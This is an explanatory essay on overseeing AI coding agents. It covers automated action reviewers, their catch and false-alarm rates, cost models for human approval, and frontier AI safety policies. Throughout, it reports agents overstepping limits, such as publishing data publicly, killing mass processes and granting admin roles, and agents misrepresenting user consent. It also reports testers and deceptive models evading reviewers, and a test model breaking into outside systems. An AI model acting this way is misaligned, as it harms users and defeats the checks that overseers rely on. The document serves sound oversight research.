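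The 17% miss rate was partly a result of Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. In the version it tested, a quick first pass flagged anything suspicious, and a slower second pass used reasoning to check the flagged actions. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of overeager actions but blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second pass removed nearly all of those false alarms but also let through some overeager actions that the first had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Whether the user asked for the action seems to be the hardest variable in the table above to assess.

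Trębacz and colleagues tested auto-review on synthetic cases because real traffic inside OpenAI contained few dangerous actions. Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions, 99.3% of prompt injections and 96.1% of the cases in a hard monitoring benchmark. The prompt injection figure covers only attacks that run outside code or steal data. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and tampering are included, though the researchers often agreed with auto-review's judgment that the additional misses weren't serious enough to block.

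### Independent tests on harder cases

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in auto mode on 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear limits on what the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went too far. Over a third of the actions that changed anything were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, its classifier missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

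Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases. They also tested the system in spring 2026, before Anthropic improved it. Still, people often give vague instructions, and those are the cases where a firm would most want a reviewer to notice that the agent is guessing.

In October, *Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode on 682 tasks, using other companies' models as both agent and classifier. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without approval in a different setup. Because the test substituted other models, the result is better evidence about auto mode's design than about the product people buy.

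Much of the harm that auto mode missed wasn't apparent from the text of the command. The study's system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed environment, shows a reviewer model what the command did, and undoes the changes if the reviewer rejects them. When Caper replaced auto mode's classifier, with the same models, harm fell to 10.0%. On a second set of tasks, in which an ordinary-looking tool damaged the user's files, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. A reviewer that only predicted a command's effects also prevented most of the damage, but it blocked 61.8% of harmless versions of the same tasks, compared with 1.0% for Caper's standard version.

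These results suggest that a firm should measure the effects of an action where it can, rather than infer them from a description. The method suits deletions better than uploads, because Caper can restore a deleted file but nobody can recall data that has left the machine. Caper therefore keeps the network off during the trial run and only records attempts to connect.

### Where the reviewer gets its information

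An oversight rule that depends on context can work as intended and still require too little oversight if someone gives it the wrong facts. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it had too little information about the environment.

The code upload shows how this can happen. Auto mode assumes that a repository is private unless its address and name, or something the classifier has read, indicate otherwise. If that assumption is wrong, the classifier applies the rules for private uploads to a public one. Instructions can also be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. If a user writes "don't push until I've reviewed it", the classifier will block uploads only while that sentence remains in the conversation record. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who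 needs a guarantee.

An agent may supply the context used to judge its own actions, and to finish a task it could describe a risky step as something the user had already approved. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's own messages and the results of its commands from the classifier's input, leaving the user's messages, the actions and the project's standing instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job with a particular number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. But Anthropic found that including the removed material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions.

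OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, sees the agent's visible messages and the results of its commands, but not its hidden reasoning. This gives it more evidence about whether an action makes sense, but also exposes it to more text that the agent or an attacker could have shaped.

Keeping the agent's words out doesn't completely remove its influence. An agent can delegate part of a job to a second agent, which treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from its user. Auto mode checks the instructions when the first agent hands them over, while it can still compare them with what the human wrote. Claude Code also offers to draft the firm's list of trusted destinations, partly from the addresses and storage locations in commands the agent ran recently. The user must accept or discard the whole draft. This approval deserves more care than most because it can let the agent's past behaviour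 help define what counts as safe in future.

### Whether a similar model makes the same mistakes

By default, one Claude model reviews another and one Codex agent reviews another. If the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots, it will tend to approve the mistakes it should catch.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two models accept something false, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The rate at which both accept it is

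p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose the agent would accept 10% of harmful actions and the reviewer 5%. Both would accept 0.5% if their errors are independent, and 5% if their errors overlap as much as possible. The reviewer only sees actions that the agent has already accepted, so it would miss 5% of the harmful actions it sees in the first case and 50% in the second. A reviewer's catch rate on somebody else's test set can therefore greatly overstate how much it will catch from an agent similar to itself.

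*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that as models become more capable, their mistakes become more similar. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate an action they have just taken as safer than the identical action presented neutrally. Both companies run the review in a separate model call, which should reduce this bias but may not reduce shared errors. Even reviews by the same model don't overlap completely; in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), they had 52.2% of their findings in common.

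Using a reviewer model from a different company may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on fixed factual claims. With one method of reading the models' judgements, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly. A more accurate reviewer from the same family can outperform a less accurate one from a different family. However, judging claims is simpler than judging an agent's actions, and Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's work.

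People aren't a fully independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed (six of 116). The numbers are small, but the commands that auto mode missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch.

### Relaxing approval as an agent proves reliable

The 2026 Singapore Consensus makes the general case for moving away from approval of every action. Its companion report on agents argues that people can't approve each step once agents carry out long chains of actions. It recommends that people instead make decisions at defined points, which the firm chooses based on the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The report counts AI-assisted review as a form of human oversight, alongside approval, monitoring and review in batches. Under its principle of graduated autonomy, an agent has to earn looser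 approval requirements. The report also calls for controls that let people pause, stop and reverse an agent, and that the agent can't tamper with.

This is sensible, but demonstrating reliability takes a lot of evidence when serious failures are rare. If an agent takes n independent actions without a serious failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 actions, the firm needs about 30,000 actions without a serious failure. A busy agent can reach that number fairly quickly, but somebody has to check the actions well enough to know that none of them failed seriously. The record also has to cover the right kind of action. Thirty thousand uploads to a private repository are little evidence of what the agent would do with a public one, and a new model may behave differently from the one that was checked.

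Auto mode only partly meets the Consensus's standard. Anthropic tested it before changing the default, but the new default applies even at a firm that has just installed the product and has no record of how the agent behaves with its systems. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

### Whether an automated reviewer can stand in for a person

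Replacing the person with a classifier changes a requirement that "a person approves every action". Whether this weakens oversight depends on how much protection the person provided. For the typical tester in Anthropic's experiment, the classifier was a large improvement. For someone who reviews every action carefully, Anthropic called it "arguably a regression", and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

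Some users have set similar limits. Vorwerck describes an engineering manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who returns to manual review before the agent comments on a colleague's code. Both added a fixed minimum of human review to a flexible rule, and both decided where it applied based on who would be affected.

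Trębacz and colleagues also report that OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and the company doesn't expect this type of system to offer firm guarantees. It also doesn't treat auto-review as protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request that looks harmless or act entirely inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed.

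A higher catch rate may also come with less control over the rule. Anthropic's early description of auto mode listed uploading directly to a project's main branch (the official version of its code) as a blocked action, but the current defaults allow it. Repeated blocks used to end an unattended run; now the agent skips the blocked action and keeps working. Anthropic has also tightened the defaults, going from "more than twenty" blocking rules to a list of over 40 kinds of action. All these changes may be improvements, but if a firm's policy is "we use auto mode with the standard rules", they have changed its oversight requirement several times without anyone at the firm deciding to change it.

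A firm can also weaken the rules by accident. If it writes its own list of unconditional blocks and leaves out the marker that retains the defaults, it loses the built-in rule against data exfiltration. A developer's personal exception can override one of the organisation's ordinary blocks. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic tells administrators to use centrally managed deny rules, which apply before the classifier runs and cannot be overridden by anybody below the administrators.

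One classifier also serves a very large number of users, so a weakness in it exists in every session at once. When a tired clerk approves a forged invoice, by contrast, another clerk may still catch the next one. The Singapore Consensus raises the related concern that people may struggle to understand and verify oversight carried out by AI systems. A firm can at least test a classifier with planted requests, as it can a clerk, but it would have to repeat the test after each update because the vendor may have changed the model, the rules or both.

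## Comparing what the two designs cost and catch

A firm choosing between approving every action and scaling approval to risk wants to know which stops more harm and how much staff time each takes. Lawyers have long argued about a similar choice, whether lawmakers should settle a law's content in advance or leave judges to work it out case by case.

### Rules, standards and the cost of deciding

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) treated the choice largely as a question of cost. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, settles in advance what people may do, while a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves that to whoever applies it later. A rule usually costs more to create, because someone has to work out the right limit, but a standard costs more each time a driver interprets it or a court applies it. Rules therefore suit frequent,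 similar cases, and standards suit rare or varied ones.

Suppose a rule takes W longer to write than a standard, and each use of the standard takes d longer than each use of the rule. The rule saves time overall once the number of uses exceeds W/d. If an engineer needs eight hours to write and test an upload rule that software can apply, and a person needs 30 seconds to judge one upload, the rule breaks even after 960 uploads. An agent that uploads code 200 times a day would reach that number in five days, but an action that comes up once a month would take 80 years.

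Agents are hard to fit into this analysis because their actions are very frequent and varied. Anthropic says developers faced "dozens or hundreds" of security decisions a day from approval prompts. Many of an agent's actions are routine, such as rerunning tests, but others are commands it writes for a single purpose and never repeats. Kaplow's reasoning suggests writing rules for the routine actions and using judgement for the others, which is roughly how auto mode and auto-review work. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for agents in general. A responsible person drafts clauses in advance, and software checks each act against them. The software refers an act back to that person if it belongs to a class the clauses reserve for human judgement.

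AI reviewers also make standards easier to apply. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that 61 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The question was which of two states' laws should govern a car accident. Some versions used a rule (the law of the place where the accident happened) and others a standard (the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case). The judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time, and GPT-5 reached it every time.

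If a model can judge an upload for one cent and the engineer costs $60 an hour, the engineer's rule pays for itself only after 48,000 uploads. High frequency is then a weaker reason to prefer rules, and the accuracy of the judgement matters more. The accident case is weak evidence about that accuracy, because the experimenters designed each version to have one correct answer, and Posner and Saran note that some of the judges' departures from it may have been legitimate discretion.

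### Asking too often and not often enough

A simple rule is both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. The $500 threshold sends the clerk a $900 rent payment that the firm has made every month for years, but lets through a $400 payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday.

Over- and under-inclusion come mainly from leaving out relevant features, which can happen in either design, so case-by-case judgement isn't the only fix. Kaplow's *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) separates how detailed a command is from when somebody supplies the detail. A rule written in advance can cover changed bank details, while a clerk told only to use good judgement may just look at the amount.

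### A formula for expected loss

To compare requirements, a firm can add up the harm it expects to get through and the cost of review:

Expected loss = Σ pᵢhᵢ(1 − cᵢ) + rm

The sum covers every action i. Here pᵢ is the probability that the action is harmful, hᵢ is the size of the harm, and cᵢ is the catch rate for that action, which is zero if nobody reviews it. The last term is the cost of one review, r, times the number of reviews, m. A rule that covers too many actions increases m, while one that leaves out actions somebody should have checked sets cᵢ to zero for those actions.

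*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a simpler test: review everything if the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. This test counts no harm from reviewed actions, so it suits a reviewer who catches every harmful action. If the reviewer misses some, review is worthwhile only when the catch rate times the expected harm exceeds the cost of review (c × p × h > r). Thirty seconds of a person's time at $60 an hour costs 50 cents. With a perfect reviewer, review is worthwhile for any action with an expected harm above 50 cents. The expected harm must be above about $2.94 if the reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions, and above $10 if the reviewer catches 5%.

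The same source also accounts for errors that spread through later unreviewed actions, which increases the harm from full autonomy. In its low-stakes example, where the harm per action is a third of the review cost, the best policy is still to review about a fifth of actions.

The catch rate also depends on m, because reviewers get tired. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes for the first 25 reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to 20%. The simulation used 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the system escalated every action, the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Escalating only the riskiest 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, including dangerous actions the reviewer never saw. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed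 fatigue and isn't a measurement of real people.

### Two hundred actions a day

A worked example shows how much the selection of actions matters. It compares approval of every action with an index, meaning whatever combination of rules and judgement picks out the risky actions for a person to approve. The assumptions are:

- The agent takes 200 actions a day, with the dangerous ones spread evenly through the day.
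- One person reviews them, catching 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, as in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers.
- Each review takes 30 seconds.
- The index flags ten actions, and the other 190 run without review.

The numbers illustrate the method and do not predict the results of any deployment. The catch rates come from an artificial setting, and the calculation simplifies the decline to a single drop after 50 prompts.

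If the person reviews everything, the average catch rate is

(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%.

A person who reviews only the ten flagged actions is still fresh and catches 17% of the dangerous ones among them. Full review catches 8% of all dangerous actions, so the index has to flag at least about 47% of them (8% ÷ 17%) for the person to stop as many. Reviewing only the flagged actions takes five minutes a day instead of 100.

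Ten actions picked at random would include only 5% of the dangerous ones, so the index has to catch more than nine times as many as random selection would. Auto mode's classifier would easily meet that requirement on Anthropic's planted commands, where it blocked 89%, but not on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, where it caught about 30% of the bad actions it reviewed.

Even with a perfect index, review stops only 17% of dangerous actions here, because the person approves the rest. If the index flags 89% of them, review stops about 15%, whereas blocking everything flagged would stop 89%. But the ten flagged actions may include harmless ones that the firm needs, and blocking would stop those too. Still, when reviewers are this poor, asking them about flagged actions lets most of the dangerous ones through.

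The 17% may be too low for flagged actions. A person who gets ten prompts a day, each with a reason for suspicion, may read them more carefully than someone who gets 200 routine ones. If that person caught half of the dangerous actions among the flagged actions, the index would need to flag only 16% of all dangerous actions to match full review.

The 47% break-even also leaves out the value of the reviewer's time. Suppose the expected harm from the day's actions is $10,000 and review costs $60 an hour. The index saves 95 minutes, worth $95, which lowers the break-even to about 41%. If the expected harm is only $1,000, full review prevents $80 of harm and costs $100, so the firm would do better with no review.

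Review can save some of the time it takes by catching ordinary mistakes before the agent builds on them. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) models the time people spend confirming an agent's work, diagnosing an error, correcting it and redoing the later steps, and uses the model to place checkpoints within a task. In a test with 48 people, these checkpoints cut completion time by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The model minimises time and is built for work that people can redo, so it doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, such as leaking a password.

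On a day with 50 actions or fewer, the person never reaches the 5% rate. Full review then catches 17%, so an index can match it only by flagging every dangerous action. In Yan's experiment, which came close to this case, a model sent one group of participants ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that went beyond the task. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, compared with 59.6% in the group asked to approve every action, a difference small enough to be chance. The first group spent 120 seconds on its decisions, and the second spent 142.

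### What happens as the agent does more

Suppose the agent now takes 2,000 actions a day and the index still flags one in twenty, or 100. Full review catches 5.3% of the dangerous actions, because nearly all the prompts come after the first 50. When the person reviews only the flagged actions, half the prompts come after the first 50, and the person catches 11% of the dangerous actions among them. The index must therefore flag about 48% (5.3/11) of all dangerous actions for the two designs to catch the same number. Full review takes 16.7 hours, more than two working days, and reviewing the flagged actions takes 50 minutes.

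The break-even point is nearly the same in these two cases, but only by coincidence. For more than 50 prompts, the average catch rate is 5% + 6/m, where m is the number of prompts and 6 is 50 × 0.12, because the catch rate is 12 percentage points higher on the first 50. If the index keeps flagging one action in twenty, its prompts eventually tire the reviewer too.

| Actions a day | Flagged | Catch rate, full review | Catch rate, flagged only | Break-even | Review time |
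|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 8.0% | 17% | 47% | 100 min or 5 min |
| 2,000 | 100 | 5.3% | 11% | 48% | 16.7 h or 50 min |
| 2,000 | 50 | 5.3% | 17% | 31% | 16.7 h or 25 min |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | 5.03% | 5.6% | 90% | 167 h or 8.3 h |
| 20,000 | 50 | 5.03% | 17% | 30% | 167 h or 25 min |

If an index flags 1,000 of 20,000 actions, it has to find 90% of the dangerous ones to match a nearly useless reviewer. If it flags only 50, it has to find 30%. A requirement that scales approval to risk should therefore limit the number of prompts each person gets, whatever share of the agent's actions that is. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer and risk tier. When the load exceeds that maximum, the firm has to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

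But the limit makes it harder for the index to find dangerous actions. Fifty actions are 0.25% of 20,000, so the index has to do about 120 times better than chance to find 30% of the dangerous ones.

Attackers can also exploit a tired reviewer by surrounding one malicious action with harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that escalated 88% of routine actions let the malicious one through 40% of the time once the attacker added 50 harmless ones. A system that escalated 26% let none through until the attacker added about 100.

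### When a few actions carry most of the harm

The break-even calculation so far treats all dangerous actions as equally bad, but the formula weights each one by the size of its harm. Suppose ten of the 200 actions are dangerous, and that nine of them would cost the firm $1,000 each and the tenth would cost $100,000.

| What the person reviews | Dangerous actions included | Expected harm prevented |
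|---|---|---|
| All 200 actions | 10 of 10 | $8,720 |
| Ten flagged actions, including the nine small dangers | 9 of 10 | $1,530 |
| Ten flagged actions, including only the large danger | 1 of 10 | $17,000 |

The 47% break-even is a share of expected harm, so a firm that tests its index by counting detections can misjudge whether it does better than full review. An index that finds only the $100,000 action does about twice as well as full review, while one that finds only the other nine dangerous actions does far worse.

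Harm from agents often comes from single actions. Anthropic describes three such actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have interrupted training on hundreds of AI chips. In the third, the agent needed read-only access to billing data but tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

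A simple trigger can sometimes find these actions. Anthropic's February study of agents built on its models found that only about 0.8% of the agents' actions appeared irreversible. At that rate, a rule requiring approval for every irreversible action would produce about 16 prompts on a day with 2,000 actions, few enough for the reviewer to stay attentive. The rule is fixed and easy to audit, but it would miss reversible actions that do serious damage before anyone undoes them.

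Some harm comes from a combination of actions. In the invoice case from Hossain and colleagues, an index that scores each action separately could give a low score both to copying the raw rows and to sending the file. Their monitor instead tracks which data went into each file, and detected 89.2% of 120 violations in their own benchmark. To use the formula in such cases, a firm has to estimate p and h for each action given the agent's earlier steps.

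The catch rate also varies by action. A clerk can check changed bank details by phoning the supplier, but may have no way to judge an unfamiliar shell command, however risky it looks. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) suggest ranking items for review by the probability of an error, times how readily a reviewer could fix it, times its impact, divided by the cost of review. They tested this on 720 written answers, half of them wrong, with capacity to review a fifth of the 720.

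Ranking by risk alone left 88% of the wrong answers uncorrected, and the fuller ranking left 72%, although both sent nearly the same number of wrong answers to review. The test involved no human reviewers and used preset rules about which errors were fixable. The fuller ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because they tended to be hard to fix. But a reviewer who can't fix an agent's action can still refuse it.

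### When review gets better

Better review can favour either design, depending on what improves. The best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment multiplied the catch rate by about 1.7 and roughly doubled the time per decision. If the catch rate rose by the same factor for every prompt in the 200-action example, full review would catch about 13.5% of the dangerous actions, and review of flagged actions would catch about 28.6% of the dangerous actions that were flagged. The break-even would stay at 47%, because both rates would rise by the same factor.

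But a firm is more likely to have time for the better prompt with ten actions than with 200, since doubling the review time adds five minutes for ten and 100 minutes for 200. If the firm uses the better prompt only for flagged actions, the index has to flag 28% of the dangerous ones to match full review with ordinary prompts.

Reducing fatigue has the opposite effect. If four people each review 50 of the 200 actions and catch 17% of the dangerous ones in their share, an index that sends ten actions to one person would have to flag every dangerous action to match them. The four reviewers would still spend 100 minutes in total, while the person with ten prompts would spend five.

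## Tying safeguards to a model's measured capability

An approval rule applies to one action at a time, whether it covers every action or only the risky ones. But some dangers depend on whether a model has a certain ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. AI companies handle these dangers with capability thresholds. A company defines a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and applies preset safeguards once a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company should stop.

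*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies of this type. Some of the safeguards protect a model from theft or filter out dangerous requests. Others require oversight of agents, such as monitoring a model's tool use during training.

### A fixed line and an uncertain measurement

OpenAI's threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity ability is a typical example. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

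OpenAI's capability threshold is fixed because the company wrote it in advance and applies it to every model. But someone still has to decide how many systems count as "many", how hardened they must be, and whether success in a test would carry over to the real world.

Even a purely numerical test requires judgment. Suppose a company sets 20 hacking tasks, puts the line at an 80% success rate, and the model solves 14. The best estimate of the model's success rate is 70%, which is below the line, but with so few tasks the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A policy that applies safeguards when a model has crossed the line would not cover this model, but a policy that applies them when the company can't rule out a crossing would.

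More tasks would narrow the range but wouldn't show whether the tasks resemble the danger. Anthropic (2026) describes this problem with biological weapons. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies end, more powerful models are available. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

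Poor testing can also make a model look less capable than it is. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first of these policies, took effect in September 2023. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it didn't yet know what models at those levels would be like.

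Anthropic called its Responsible Scaling Policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied the company would pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

The commitment always had an exception, which Anthropic later widened. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and Anthropic's AI could help prevent it. Under version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation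 if it did so. This exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the pause to be binding.

Smaller amendments also made the policy easier to meet. According to Anthropic's (2026) version log, the company once finished its evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. Anthropic reasonably argued that this would prevent rushed, low-quality tests. In May 2025, version 2.2 added a footnote that removed sophisticated insiders generally from the threats the ASL-3 security standard had to withstand. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that same month.

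Still, the threshold had an effect. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous biological and chemical content in both requests and answers. Anthropic says the policy led it to build them, and that some other companies have since built similar ones. This is Anthropic's own account, but the classifiers exist and the policy had called for them in advance.

### What version 3.0 changed

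Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separates the measures the company will take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry.

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Implied pause | No implied pause |
| Competitors' conduct | Strong safeguards by default, which Anthropic may lower if competitors lack them | Weaker safeguards by default, which Anthropic raises if competitors do or if it has a clear lead |
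| AI research threshold | Full automation of an entry-level remote researcher's work, with a higher threshold above it | Two years of AI progress compressed into one |
| Security against theft by states | Required at a higher level | Recommended for the industry |
| Reporting | Mainly documents about individual models | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a public roadmap of safety goals |

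The ASL-3 protections stayed in place. A Risk Report covers Anthropic's public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risk. It assesses the overall risk and explains why Anthropic decided to go ahead. The roadmap lists goals, such as new security research. Anthropic publicly grades its progress on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments.

The reversal in how Anthropic treats competitors' conduct matters because companies keep much of their security secret. If everyone knew exactly what safeguards each company used, the old and new defaults might lead to much the same result. But when Anthropic can't tell what a competitor is doing, the new default leaves it with weaker safeguards instead of the strong ones it had under the old default.

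On 10 February, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower AI research threshold, but added that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks of a model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the lower threshold and the obligation, so no future model can trigger that requirement. By then, Anthropic had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for a model to cross the threshold, and its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis as an affirmative case.

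Anthropic gives three main reasons for the rewrite. Its evidence about whether models had crossed the thresholds was too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And the highest requirements were beyond what a single company could meet. A report from the research organisation RAND described the top level of its security scale for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as "currently not possible". Anthropic's underlying argument is that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers might take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

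Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They consider the competition problem real and already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. If Anthropic had kept the commitment and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each new model added little risk, even when that was untrue. They think an honest statement of what the company will do is better than a promise it won't keep, and they value the reports, especially those on models that only Anthropic's staff can use.

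The case against the rewrite, much of which Williams and Freund also accept, is that even a promise Anthropic might not have kept had some effect. Breaking it would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, and an actual pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable but justifies deployment won't have the same effect. Anthropic had also let people believe that the commitment was firmer than it was, which gives them less reason to trust the new ones. Other companies copied the original policy and may now weaken their own commitments without adopting the new reporting. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic could have made more commitments that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that a company that blames weak regulation should campaign harder for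 stronger rules.

Anthropic largely assesses itself under both designs. Version 3.0 required outside review of a Risk Report only if the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an Anthropic governance body, the power to request such reviews. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The policy changed three times within about three months of the rewrite.

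### The incentive not to declare a threshold crossed

Another reason Anthropic gave is that whenever crossing a capability threshold triggers very expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive not to declare it crossed.

Suppose a company would lose K in delay and engineering by declaring that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and R in harm, lawsuits and lost trust by failing to declare a real crossing. If the company puts the probability of a crossing at q, declaring is worthwhile only when qR > K, or q > K/R. With R at $10 billion, q must exceed 5% if the response is safeguards costing $500 million, and 60% if it is a pause costing $6 billion. A tougher response can therefore weaken a threshold even when the threshold itself stays the same, because the company wants far more evidence before it accepts that a model has crossed it.

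A company can reclassify a whole model without lying. If the model solves 14 of 20 tasks and the company fears the consequences, it can ask for another round of tests or decide that the tasks were unrealistically easy. Outsiders can seldom check the reclassification because they don't have the model or the full results.

There's no direct evidence that the incentive changed any of Anthropic's decisions. In the biological case, the company accepted the safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold. Treating "we can't rule it out" as a crossing partly counters the incentive, because doubt then leads to more protection. But Anthropic still decides when it can rule a crossing out, and it does so under the same financial pressure.

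### OpenAI's framework and the exceptions for competitors

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in each category of risk (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI could deploy a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was Medium or lower, and could continue developing it only if that rating was High or lower.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), kept only the High and Critical levels and applied them to a model's abilities. A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group reviews reports on the model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation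 to the company's leadership.

Reactions to the revision were mixed. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, argued that the two lower levels had helped people compare models, even though they never restricted anything. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the clearer account of how tests and safeguards fit together and the new attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But because OpenAI hadn't stated how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, the critic concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". In Kaplow's terms, OpenAI had attached a standard to a rule, since it defined in advance the ability that triggers the safeguards but left their adequacy to judgement.

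The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Such exceptions make each company's policy depend on the least careful company. Suppose twelve developers each have an independent 95% chance of keeping their safeguards for a year. The chance that at least one lapses is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. If the other eleven all used an exception, a single lapse could lead them to weaken their safeguards too. This overstates the danger, since a lapse by a company with weak models wouldn't matter much and OpenAI's conditions limit how far it could lower its own safeguards.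 But keeping safeguards stronger than a competitor's requires little if the competitor has almost none.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which was on version 3.0 when METR made its comparison, has a similar design. The company calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and runs tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. It then reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases the model. It also warns that its protections will reduce the risk to society only if other developers adopt similar ones. All three companies therefore combine a fixed definition of the dangerous ability with a judgement about evidence, and link the protection they can offer to what other developers do.

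### Whether OpenAI's threshold held for Astra

OpenAI's framework faced its hardest test in August 2026, with a model called Astra. Shortly before, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of another unreleased model, that model broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Because the two events overlapped, the threshold's effect is harder to judge.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
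|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements |
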